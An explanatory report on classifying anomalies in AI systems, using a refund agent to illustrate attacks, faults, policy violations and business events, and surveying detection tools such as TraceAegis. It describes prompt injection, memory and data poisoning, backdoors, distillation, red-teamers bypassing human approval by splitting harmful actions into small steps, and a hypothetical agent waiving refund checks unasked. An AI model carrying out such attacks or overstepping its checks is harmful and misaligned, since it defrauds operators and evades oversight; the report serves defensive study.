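# Classes of anomalies in AI systems: attacks, system faults, policy violations and unexpected business events

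## What is an anomaly in an AI system, and what are the four classes?

An anomaly in an AI system is an observation, or a sequence of events, that departs from a stated reference of what is normal or expected. For example, a chatbot may suddenly answer in the wrong language, or a fraud filter may block ten times as many payments as it did the week before. Operators look for anomalies because some are the first sign of harm, but an anomaly alone seldom shows what caused it. This report sorts anomalies by cause into four classes: attacks, system faults (a component has broken), policy violations (someone has breached a rule) and unexpected business events (the business around the system has changed). This is a working division, not an official standard, and the boundaries between the classes are not always clear.

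### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed AI system includes more than a model. Many recent systems are AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that take a series of actions towards a goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes the software side as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists what surrounds any running system: the physical world, administrators, users, service providers, infrastructure such as power and time signals, and intruders.

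A retailer might use an AI agent to handle complaints and pay refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy and calls a payments tool. It is allowed to pay up to £100 without human approval. On an ordinary weekday afternoon it pays about 200 refunds, but one Tuesday it pays 600. Whoever investigates has records from six sources.

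| Part | In the refund agent | Typical records |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that reads the complaint and picks the next step | Model version, prompts, outputs, response times |
| Data | Order history, the refund policy, notes from earlier chats | Database queries, document versions, retrieved passages |
| Tools | Order lookup, payments, email | Each call with its parameters, result and error code |
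| Infrastructure | Servers, network, accounts and keys | Uptime, delays, logins, configuration changes |
| Users | Customers, and staff who take over hard cases | Messages, account histories, complaints, overrides |
| Organisation | Refund rules, approvals, trading plans | Policy documents, sign-offs, recall notices, promotion calendars |

An agent's trace is the time-ordered record of its inputs, model calls, tool calls and outputs. A good trace covers the model and the tools in detail but includes almost nothing about the organisation. For example, the only record of a product recall may be an email from a supplier to a buyer, in a mailbox that no monitoring software reads.

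### Normal by what standard?

Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025) review the definitions in use in *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems* and keep two conditions. An anomaly is relative to some notion of normality, and it departs from that notion considerably. The notion can come from statistics, a written rule or people's expectations, and these often conflict.

A statistical detector learns its reference from past behaviour. Suppose the retailer's weekday afternoons average 200 refunds with a standard deviation of 25. Tuesday's total of 600 is then (600 − 200) / 25 = 16 standard deviations above the mean, and any sensible threshold would catch it. The method is very convenient because nobody has to define a correct afternoon, but it uses past behaviour as the standard, even if that behaviour was wrong. If the agent had overpaid every customer since it went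 live, a detector trained on those months would treat overpayment as normal.

An anomaly can also be defined as a breach of a written specification or rule. Under the rule "No refund above £100 without approval", a single unapproved refund of £101 is anomalous even if the amount is statistically normal. But a rule covers only what the people who wrote it foresaw. This one limits the size of each refund, so 600 refunds of £40 would not break it.

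People's expectations are the hardest reference to automate and sometimes the one that matters most. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the specification was defective. They concede that such failures can be "subjective and disputable" and that people may recognise them only by their consequences. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and maintain agent systems, gives the example of an agent that builds a software project. The build finishes without an error and the system's records show nothing unusual, yet the program contains bugs or lacks a feature that the user asked for.

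An alert should therefore include the reference used for comparison. The person on duty can check or dispute "refunds are 16 standard deviations above the weekday mean" more easily than "refunds are abnormal."

### Anomaly, failure and incident

Anomaly, fault, error and failure have distinct meanings, though everyday usage often blurs them. An anomaly is a departure from a reference and may be harmless or even welcome. A failure is more serious. Avižienis and colleagues say a failure occurs when the service that users receive deviates from correct service. In their account, a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error, an error is the part of the system's internal state that is wrong, and a failure follows if the error reaches users. For example, a bug in the retailer's currency conversion (the fault) writes a wrong amount into an order record (the error), and some weeks later a customer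 gets the wrong refund (the failure). If that customer never asks for a refund, the error stays in the record and no failure occurs.

So anomalies and failures overlap, but they aren't the same. A model that has always underpaid customers in one region fails them every day, but its figures are steady, so there is no anomaly. An afternoon with 600 refunds, all of them owed, is anomalous even though nothing has failed.

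Wang and colleagues define anomalies in agent systems more narrowly, as events that disrupt a task or prevent its effective completion, which comes close to equating anomaly with failure. This definition suits engineers who want a list of things to repair. However, it excludes the afternoon of correct refunds because every task succeeded, even though the finance department would want to know about it. The wider definition includes such cases but also leads to more alerts when nothing is wrong.

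An event becomes an "incident" only when someone judges it to be one. The NIST guide by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, including power cuts and natural disasters. Analysts then decide whether an adverse cybersecurity event is a cybersecurity incident. It is one if it actually or imminently jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. This definition covers attacks and many rule breaches, but not a surge of genuine customers. Anthropic and Microsoft have both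 told NIST that it does not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Anomalies also differ in how much an observer must examine to notice them. A point anomaly is a single observation that is odd on its own, such as a 200,000-word complaint sent to an agent whose customers usually write fifty words. A contextual anomaly is odd only given the time, the place or the state of the system. For example, a lookup in the payroll database is routine for an agent that serves the personnel department, but alarming during a conversation about a kettle.

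A collective anomaly is a set of observations that look normal individually but are odd together. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites a case in which researchers copied the behaviour of a credit-risk model in less than ten minutes by sending it 1,150 queries. Any one of those queries could have come from an ordinary customer.

An anomaly's shape can suggest its cause. Puppala (2026), in *Enterprise Process Control Tower for IT-Led Improvement*, finds all three shapes among errors in the electronic documents that companies exchange. One malformed file is a point anomaly. A posting that fails only because the accounting period has closed is contextual, since the same document would have gone through a week earlier. A burst of identical failures from one trading partner is collective and suggests broken infrastructure more than bad data.

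This is only a hint, however. *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2020) sorts anomalies into nine basic types and 63 subtypes using only properties of the data, such as whether the values are numbers or categories and whether the oddity lies in one case or in a group. None of the subtypes is "attack" or "fault", because a dataset is rarely enough to determine what caused its strange values. An anomaly's shape even depends on how the analyst arranges the data. The retailer's Tuesday is a collective anomaly made of 600 ordinary refunds in a list of single payments, but one point far above the rest in a chart of afternoon totals.

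### Four classes on four criteria

The four classes concern what lies behind an anomaly, and each answers a different question.

In an attack, someone deliberately makes the system act against the interests of its operator or users. A system fault is a defect in the hardware, software, data or model that produces wrong behaviour without an adversary. A policy violation is an action by a user, an employee or an AI agent that breaches a law, a contract, a permission or an organisational rule. An unexpected business event is a legitimate but unforeseen change outside the system, in customers, markets or operations, that makes the system's data or workload unusual.

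Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar make a distinction similar to this last one, separating internal sources of anomalies, such as component failures and human error, from external ones, such as new regulation and resource shortages. Outside origin alone would not be enough to define the class, since most attackers also come from outside. The definition also needs the word "legitimate" to exclude attacks.

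Because the criteria differ, one event can belong to two classes. Wang and colleagues use the term "security anomalies" for operations that violate security policies, access rules or identity constraints, and they note that hostile inputs may induce them. If a stranger tricks an agent into opening a forbidden file, the event is both an attack and a policy violation. Attacks and faults occur together even more often. According to Avižienis and colleagues, something external can harm a system only if the system already contains a vulnerability, which is itself an internal fault. When a missing check allows a theft, an investigator sees one event but has to record both the attack (the theft) and the fault (the missing check).

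An unexpected business event can also occur together with a system fault. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe systems that work in the environment where their makers tested them but cannot adapt to a different one. In one experiment, software agents learned to avoid lava in a simulation, then failed when the researchers moved the lava slightly. A heatwave that changes what people buy is a business event, and a forecasting model that goes badly wrong because of it also has a fault. The only combination ruled out by definition is a business event that is itself an attack or a policy violation, because a business event is a legitimate change. An attack or violation may still happen during the event and be hidden by it.

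### Four stories for one afternoon

Back to the retailer's Tuesday, with its 600 refunds, each below £100. At least four explanations fit.

Somebody may have discovered that the agent skips its check that the goods have come back if the "reason for return" box contains a sentence worded like an instruction from head office. The trick spreads through a chat group, and by three o'clock hundreds of accounts are using it. Security engineers call this prompt injection, which means placing hostile instructions in text that a language model reads.

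Or the payments service has slowed down. The agent sends a payment, receives no confirmation in time, assumes the attempt failed and retries twice. All three payments go through, so the usual 200 customers receive 600 refunds without anyone intending harm.

In the policy violation story, a shift supervisor with a backlog of angry customers edits the agent's instructions so that it stops enforcing the 30-day limit on returns. The supervisor has the password needed to make this change but isn't authorised to make it. In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues classed such acts as deliberate, non-malicious faults, in which an operator knowingly breaks an operating procedure without realising what damage may follow.

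The business event is a recall. A manufacturer finds that the switch on one of its kettles can overheat and tells buyers to ask for their money back. Four hundred extra customers request refunds, and the agent correctly pays them all.

A single case can combine classes. For example, on the day of a recall, a fraudster can claim for kettles that nobody bought, which combines an attack with an unexpected business event. An agent that began to waive checks without being told to, just to clear its queue, would not fit neatly into any of the four classes. NIST, NSA and CISA call a significant case of this kind a control incident.

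The dashboard shows the same total in every version. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) wrote that anomaly detectors should warn operators of hazards and flag malicious use. Because an alarm alone would not be enough for either purpose, they also asked for detectors that help locate an anomaly's source and separate real hazards from negligible nuisances. The retailer therefore needs evidence beyond that total: the text in the return box for the first story, duplicate payment references for the second, the edit history of the agent's instructions for the third, and a recall notice for the fourth.

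### Older divisions

Computing researchers distinguished malicious faults from non-malicious ones before modern AI. A joint committee on the concepts of fault-tolerant computing began work in 1980, which led to the 2004 taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues. The taxonomy classifies faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arises in development or in use, inside or outside the system, from nature or from people, and with or without malice. Each viewpoint has two options, giving 256 possible combinations, of which the taxonomy keeps 31 as likely.

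The 2004 scheme can confuse modern readers because it treats an attack as a kind of fault. It classes Trojan horses and intrusion attempts as "malicious faults", whereas "system fault" in the fourfold division excludes an adversary. The 2004 scheme also has no separate category for unexpected business events. The closest is an omission in the specification, where the designers failed to describe the conditions in which the system would have to operate. A recall that overwhelms a refund system would therefore count as a design oversight, which is sometimes fair, although no retailer can list every recall in advance.

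Fifteen years later, Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard applied the same distinction to machine learning, because engineers, lawyers and policymakers lacked common terms for its failures. They list eleven intentional failures, in which an active adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones, in which the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". One of the six is reward hacking, where a system trained to maximise a score raises it in a way its designers did not want. As a result of this work, Microsoft changed its development process so that engineers who build machine-learning systems work from a written model of the threats to those systems.

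For each of the eleven attacks in their table, they asked whether the attacker violates the traditional technological notion of access or authorisation, and for seven the answer was no. For instance, an attacker needs only an ordinary user account to poison a chatbot that learns from its conversations. An attacker can therefore intend harm without breaching any permission, which is a reason to keep attacks and policy violations as separate classes even though they often coincide.

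The 2019 lists cover little else. They omit the employee who bends a rule with good intentions, and they include a change in customers' behaviour only as a weakness of the model that encounters it. Later official work has mostly expanded the classification of attacks. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy focused on attacks on agentic systems, while Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed just two categories of incident: AI under attack, and misuse or malfunction. The four classes divide the cases without an attacker more finely because those cases need different responses. The duplicate payments need an engineer, the supervisor's edit needs a manager, and the recall may need only a larger refund budget for the week.

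## What do attacks on AI systems look like in the logs?

Many attackers of AI systems use an ordinary account or web page instead of breaking in, so the logs contain the usual kinds of messages and tool calls. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes attackers who tried to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working that a model does before its final answer. They manipulated conversations with the models rather than breaking encryption or getting into a database. Sometimes a single record reveals an attack like this, but often the evidence is a pattern across thousands of records, and some of it is outside the operator's logs.

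### Poisoned data and compromised components

An attacker's earliest opportunity is data poisoning, which means planting documents in a model's training data, often to create a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, its average scores barely change. A single triggered output looks like an odd mistake, so an investigator may recognise the backdoor only after comparing several such outputs and finding the same phrase in every input. The investigator can also check the training data if the developer recorded where each document came from.

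Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stayed nearly constant across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the data. The same number of documents makes up a share about 43 times smaller in the largest dataset than in the smallest, so a check that looks for an unusually large block of suspicious text works worst on the largest datasets.

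After training, the operator adds components from other suppliers. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker tampers with one of these components. In conventional software, this leaves a changed program file, but an agent's components also include plain text, such as the description the model reads to decide when and how to call a tool. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) describes attacks that insert instructions into such text without changing any program file. An operator who kept the old description can find the change by comparing it with the new one. Microsoft recommends fixing the version of each external tool and monitoring it for changes. An operator who does neither may notice only the effects, such as a refund agent that has begun to send an email after every order lookup.

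Such tampering is already common in some places. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, had 336 malicious plugins in its marketplace, according to Microsoft. Some were credential stealers disguised as trading bots.

Evidence of a compromised supplier may never appear in the operator's own logs. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web address and canary credentials, which are fake logins that alert their owner when anyone tries them. Third parties opened the addresses and used the credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* by the newsletter writer BagheeraAltered (2026). Dragos reported evidence of compromised providers, unauthorised access to prompts by companies that resell computing for AI models,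 and poor data handling. Even one use of a canary credential is strong evidence of a leak, because nobody has a legitimate reason to try it, but it does not show whether a thief or a careless supplier was responsible.

### Instructions in the input

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types hostile instructions into the conversation, usually to obtain secrets or trigger a forbidden action. The session log contains both the message and the model's reply, so one exchange can prove the attack. Earlier failed attempts may also give warning. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) set an automated attacker against a chatbot whose instructions contained three secrets. The attacker made ten attempts per round. Where a defence eventually broke, the attacker had almost no success until a single round, between round 39 and round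 277, in which it obtained most or all of the secrets. The log of such an attack contains hundreds of failures before the success. An operator who counts refusals per account could act on them, unless the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts.

Indirect prompt injection is harder to reconstruct because the hostile text arrives in a document, web page or tool result that the agent reads for an innocent user. Investigators need both the retrieved text and a record of the action that followed. Many operators log the action but not the text, and the source may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

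Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,675 web pages with injections for *BrowseSafe++*, including 32,187 built around text that a browser agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Few of the instructions were invisible to people. Only 586 were in hidden text, while 11,105 were in ordinary paragraphs. Language was a better clue, since about a quarter of the injections were in a language that the page around them didn't use, most often English on a non-English page.

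The wording of an input reliably reveals only the crudest attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that detectors based on textual patterns catch 95% to 100% of injections that openly override earlier instructions or ask for data, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections that lack telltale keywords. In those subtle cases, the agent's next action is often better evidence than the text. For example, it is odd for an agent to open a customer's order and then email its contents to an unknown address, even if the request seems harmless.

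The text may also leave the author's motive unclear. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the Chinese cloud provider had been sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described the prompts as an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. The agent's log would contain the same request if a thief had written it. Either way, the request works against the interests of the person whose agent hands over private files, as the definition of an attack requires.

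### Memory poisoning

Some agents keep notes between conversations, so an attacker who plants a false note can influence decisions long afterwards. The log has separate entries for the agent storing the note and later using it. According to research by the security company Forcepoint, reported in TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026), an agent may retrieve and trust the planted "fact" weeks later, in an unrelated task. Anyone who examines only the later conversation will see an agent consulting its memory, which is normal.

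Companies have used this technique for advertising. In February, Microsoft (2026) described website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" that contained hidden instructions. Clicking one opened an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in to make it remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The instruction was in the button's web address, so a single log entry could reveal it. A later recommendation for that company's products would look normal unless the assistant also recorded the source of each memory.

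### Copying the model and recovering its training data

In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and trains another model on the answers. AI developers call this training method distillation, and it is legitimate when a company uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. The queries alone are therefore weak evidence of an attack, and it is more useful to look at their volume, coordination between accounts and who is behind the accounts.

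The best-documented case is a set of distillation campaigns against Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes them to three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could produce. The campaigns also breached Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions, so they were policy violations as well as attacks.

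Even a complete set of one provider's logs may cover only part of a campaign. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies (2026) reports that the companies divide their work among several providers and use resellers that obscure who is sending the requests. The advisory recommends looking for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, heavy use relative to the subscription, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. It also asks providers to compare their records with one another.

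Other attackers query a model to learn about its training data. Membership inference estimates whether a particular person's record was in the data, which could reveal, for instance, that the person was a patient at a certain clinic. Model inversion reconstructs some of the private information in the data. The 2019 list by Siva Kumar and colleagues includes both among the attacks that need no unauthorised access. A single reply that contains someone's private record word for word is enough to show a leak. Membership inference leaves much less evidence in the logs, perhaps only a series of slightly varied queries about the same person, each with an ordinary answer.

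### Resource exhaustion

An attacker may only want to make a system slow, unavailable or expensive to run. The signs are longer response times, higher token counts and a larger bill. A flood of small requests is visible only in totals, and a surge of real customers can produce a similar graph. But a single request can also make a language model use a lot of computing. Chen and colleagues mention attacks that slow an agent by making it do unnecessary reasoning. Such a request stands out individually because it uses far more computing than usual.

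### What a year of red teaming added

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a first taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. The taxonomy separates security failures, which harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures that occur only in agents, such as those in messages between two agents, from older problems that agents make more serious. As an example of these older problems, the team showed how an attacker could corrupt an agent's memory and use it to steal data.

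The 2025 version relied heavily on interviews and forecasts. By version 2.0, in June 2026, Microsoft could draw on twelve months of attacks against deployed agents, and it added seven failure modes. The examples below apply these new modes to the refund agent.

| Added failure mode | What happens | Possible case in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party component brings in instructions that change the agent's behaviour | An updated order-lookup tool has an extra sentence in its description |
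| Goal hijacking | Instructions that appear to serve the task redirect the agent's final goal | The agent starts clearing complaints by paying all of them |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and nobody checks | A chat agent presents itself as the approvals manager |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | An image or screen contains instructions that people overlook | A customer's photo of a kettle includes text meant for the agent |
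| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps | A false remark about returns policy affects a payment ten messages later |
| Abuse of tool protocols and plugins | An attacker exploits the standard connection between agents and tools | One supplier's tool changes how the agent uses the payments tool |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | A customer learns which refunds go to a human for checking |

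The tests changed Microsoft's view of which weaknesses matter most. Red teamers bypassed human approval more consistently than any other control, sometimes by dividing a harmful action into small steps, none of which clearly needed review. In several tests, a hostile input from outside led to serious results, such as data theft, with no human action after the agent started. Capability disclosure had seemed fairly minor in chatbots, but in agents it often gave attackers the information they needed for the next stage, and they could frequently get that information just by asking.

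The most important result for anyone reading logs is that in a contaminated session, neither the first misleading input nor any later step is clearly abnormal alone. Detection requires analysing the whole session, "something most systems did not have", according to Microsoft. Microsoft's published summary describes frequencies in words, such as "very high", and gives no counts. The summary is good evidence of what skilled testers can do to current agents, but weaker evidence of how often criminals do it.

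### TraceAegis: learning the normal order of tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) examines whole sequences of tool calls. It needs only the calls, with their order, inputs and outputs, which an operator can record at the gateway between the agent and its tools. It is designed to work without access to the agent's instructions or reasoning.

Their main example is an agent for a clinic. A patient describes some symptoms, and the agent fetches a list of recognised symptom keywords. It then uses another tool to find which departments suit those keywords, and gets a checklist from each department.

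TraceAegis first learns the order from past traces that the operator regards as normal. It gives every tool a level based on its earliest position in any trace, then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all traces. The keyword tool is on level 1 and the recommendation tool on level 2. The department tools share level 3, because some patients go to orthopaedics before psychiatry and others go to psychiatry first.

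Next, it splits each trace into short units with one tool from each level. A visit for ankle pain and anxiety becomes two units: keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics; and keywords, recommendation, psychiatry. This avoids false alarms when a patient's departments come in a new order.

TraceAegis then uses a language model to convert each unit into a rule about what should connect the steps, for example that knee pain leads to orthopaedics. If another trace has the same sequence of tools but begins with arm pain, the system merges the two rules, so that either symptom may lead to orthopaedics. Liu and colleagues call the resulting rules behavioural constraints.

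A new trace then goes through two checks. TraceAegis splits it into units and looks for any that never occurred in the past. If the agent visited a department before it looked up the keywords, the system reports an order violation. If the order is familiar, a language model compares the content with the learned rules. If an agent follows a normal sequence but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, TraceAegis reports a semantic inconsistency because the steps do not make sense together. A trace P is normal only if it passes both the structural and the semantic check, written as Normal(P) = Struc(P) ∧ Sem(P).

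Liu and colleagues built a test set around the clinic agent and an agent that handles a car manufacturer's purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. Half of the abnormal traces contained unfamiliar, malicious sequences, and the other half had a familiar order but the wrong content. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies caught) and has a maximum of 1. The best versions of TraceAegis scored 0.965 on the clinic and 0.936 on purchasing.

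The structure contributed more than the language model. GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of the 150 purchasing anomalies with a familiar order when Liu and colleagues asked it to judge the traces directly, and 130 when it ran as part of TraceAegis. On the clinic traces, removing the levels from TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B cut its F1 score from 0.948 to 0.499, because the system then merged several kinds of visit into one muddled rule. A weak model still limited the results. With the smallest model tested, TraceAegis caught only 64 of the same 150 purchasing anomalies.

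A smaller share of TraceAegis's alarms would be correct in daily use than in the test. The best clinic version's precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a test that had equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces and a false positive rate of about 3.3%. With the same error rates, if a real clinic had 10,000 traces, 100 of them abnormal, TraceAegis would catch about 96 of the abnormal traces and wrongly flag about 330 normal ones, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

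A technology company also tried TraceAegis during a red-team exercise on an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. The agent normally collects context, prepares the material, analyses the code, runs tests to verify its findings, and then writes a report. In one attack, the testers hid a payload in a configuration file. After reading the file, the agent wrote its report before it had verified anything. Each action was routine and the file contained no obviously malicious text, but the order was wrong. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 crafted path anomalies (94.3%). It also found 14 clearly abnormal instructions among 1,087 tool responses. Liu and colleagues do not report a false positive rate or how many hostile instructions TraceAegis missed.

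TraceAegis detects departures from an agent's history, whatever their cause. A legitimate new workflow or an accidental tool error that sends a patient with a cough to psychiatry would also trigger it. It also assumes the past traces contain no undetected attacks. Liu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knew which sequences it had learned and tried to stay within them.

### An adversary who adapts

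That omission matters because attackers, unlike the causes of most other anomalies, adapt to detection. A failing disk produces the same errors whether or not anyone has installed an alarm, but an attacker can find out what triggers the alarm and do something else. A detector's score on a fixed collection of old attacks therefore overstates the protection it will give against new ones.

Chen and colleagues tested seven AI agents against injections copied exactly from websites. The attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks. When an automated attacker could revise each injection after a failure, for up to 64 attempts in total, the success rate rose to 30.66% against the most resistant agent, Claude Sonnet 5, and to 95.41% against the least resistant, Kimi K2.

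Those figures are for agents, but purpose-built detectors have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Four were detectors that screen text for hostile instructions. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The automated attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker often cannot, but people in a competition with over 500 participants also got past all the detectors, often with less information. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, but they object to treating a good score on old attacks as proof of security.

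Tests with fixed attacks remain common. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), for example, evaluates detectors only against an attacker who receives no feedback and never adapts. Such a test can rule out a poor detector, but it cannot show that a detector will keep working once attackers adapt to it.

Real attackers adapt too. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies accused of distilling American models automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, and they check the answers they receive for signs of countermeasures. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence of a reduction in harvested data of around 90% to 99%. Providers have to keep repeating such measurements because attackers have a strong incentive to change their methods.

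An operator could make a detector more sensitive, but it would then flag more innocent material. Chen and colleagues asked 16 models to pick out the pages with injections. GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacks on pages in their original web format, but it also flagged 14% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of the clean pages and caught about 80% of the attacks. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained did better on both counts, flagging 1.35% of the clean pages, although it had learned from attacks in the same collection. In their raw data, an existing classifier and a set of keyword cues had flagged about 1.09 million distinct pages as possible attacks. After further checks by three models, only 5.3% of those pages turned out to contain an instruction meant to redirect an agent.

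A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. When a model followed an injection in Chen and colleagues' tests, it flagged the same page as an attack in a separate test 74.15% of the time. The check therefore needs to run outside the agent and be able to stop it.

Deep and colleagues compared defences inside and outside the model. None had failed completely after 25 rounds, but every defence that relied on a model's own judgement had done so within 300. The exception was a filter in ordinary application code, which blocked any reply that contained text from the chatbot's secret instructions. The researchers recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the filter, either alone or combined with the other defences. However, the scoring also searched for exact text, so a secret disclosed in altered form could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. Most of the authors work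 for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences.

A fixed rule in code is most dependable when the forbidden outcome is easy to define. If the retailer's payments tool itself rejects every unapproved refund above £100, no wording in a complaint can raise the limit. Many small refunds would still get through, so the retailer also needs a detector that checks refunds across the whole afternoon.

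## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

One possible explanation for the retailer's 600 refunds is that a slow payments service caused the agent to refund 200 customers three times each. Unlike an attacker, a fault like this does not adapt to avoid an alarm. Engineers can often reproduce it, and they can test a suspected cause by repairing only that part and checking whether the result is then correct. The table applies this test to four layers of an AI system.

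| Layer | What goes wrong | Typical symptom | Best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Hardware errors, misrouted requests, bugs in the software that runs the model | Errors and delays, or worse answers for some users only | Send the same prompts to every type of server and compare the answers |
| Data pipeline | Missing, stale or mis-scaled fields | A field's values jump for no reason that staff or customers can confirm | Recompute the field from the raw records |
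| Model | False statements, bias | The same error on every server, even with correct data | Compare answers with a trusted record, or change one detail in many otherwise identical cases |
| Agent | Loops, lost context, wrong tool, stopping too early | An odd sequence of steps in the trace | Correct one step and rerun the rest |

A fault in one layer of the system may cause symptoms in another. If last night's update of the order table failed, the agent may refund the wrong item because the right order is missing. So it makes sense to check the infrastructure and the data before changing the model or the agent. An agent that oversteps its instructions is a separate problem, because every component may be working as designed.

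### Infrastructure faults

Some infrastructure faults are easy to notice because requests fail. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) describes two incidents in January, when mismatched server settings overloaded some machines and raised error rates for about two hours in total. In the incident covered by *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Anthropic announced a fix six minutes after first reporting elevated errors. Slow responses are also easy to measure. In November 2026, OpenAI described a system of AI agents that finds and fixes performance problems in ChatGPT.

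A fault is much harder to notice when every request succeeds but some of the answers get worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, explains how three such faults overlapped.

The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers, which were meant for a forthcoming feature that allowed inputs of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% for an hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

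The second fault was a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. From 25 August, it occasionally caused the model to give a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug involved a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. To choose the next token, Claude calculates a probability for each candidate and picks at random among the likely ones. Parts of this calculation ran at different numerical precision, so they could give different answers about which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it deployed what it believed was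 a proper fix and removed the workaround. This exposed another bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient.

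Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. Its usual tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

Averages can easily hide a misrouting fault. Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 70% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall score falls by only 0.16 percentage points. If 16% do, it falls by 3.2 points. Comparing the two types of server would show the full 20-point gap. Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems, which should help with misrouting. Its post-mortem gives the share of requests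 affected but not how much worse the answers were, so outsiders cannot judge the total harm.

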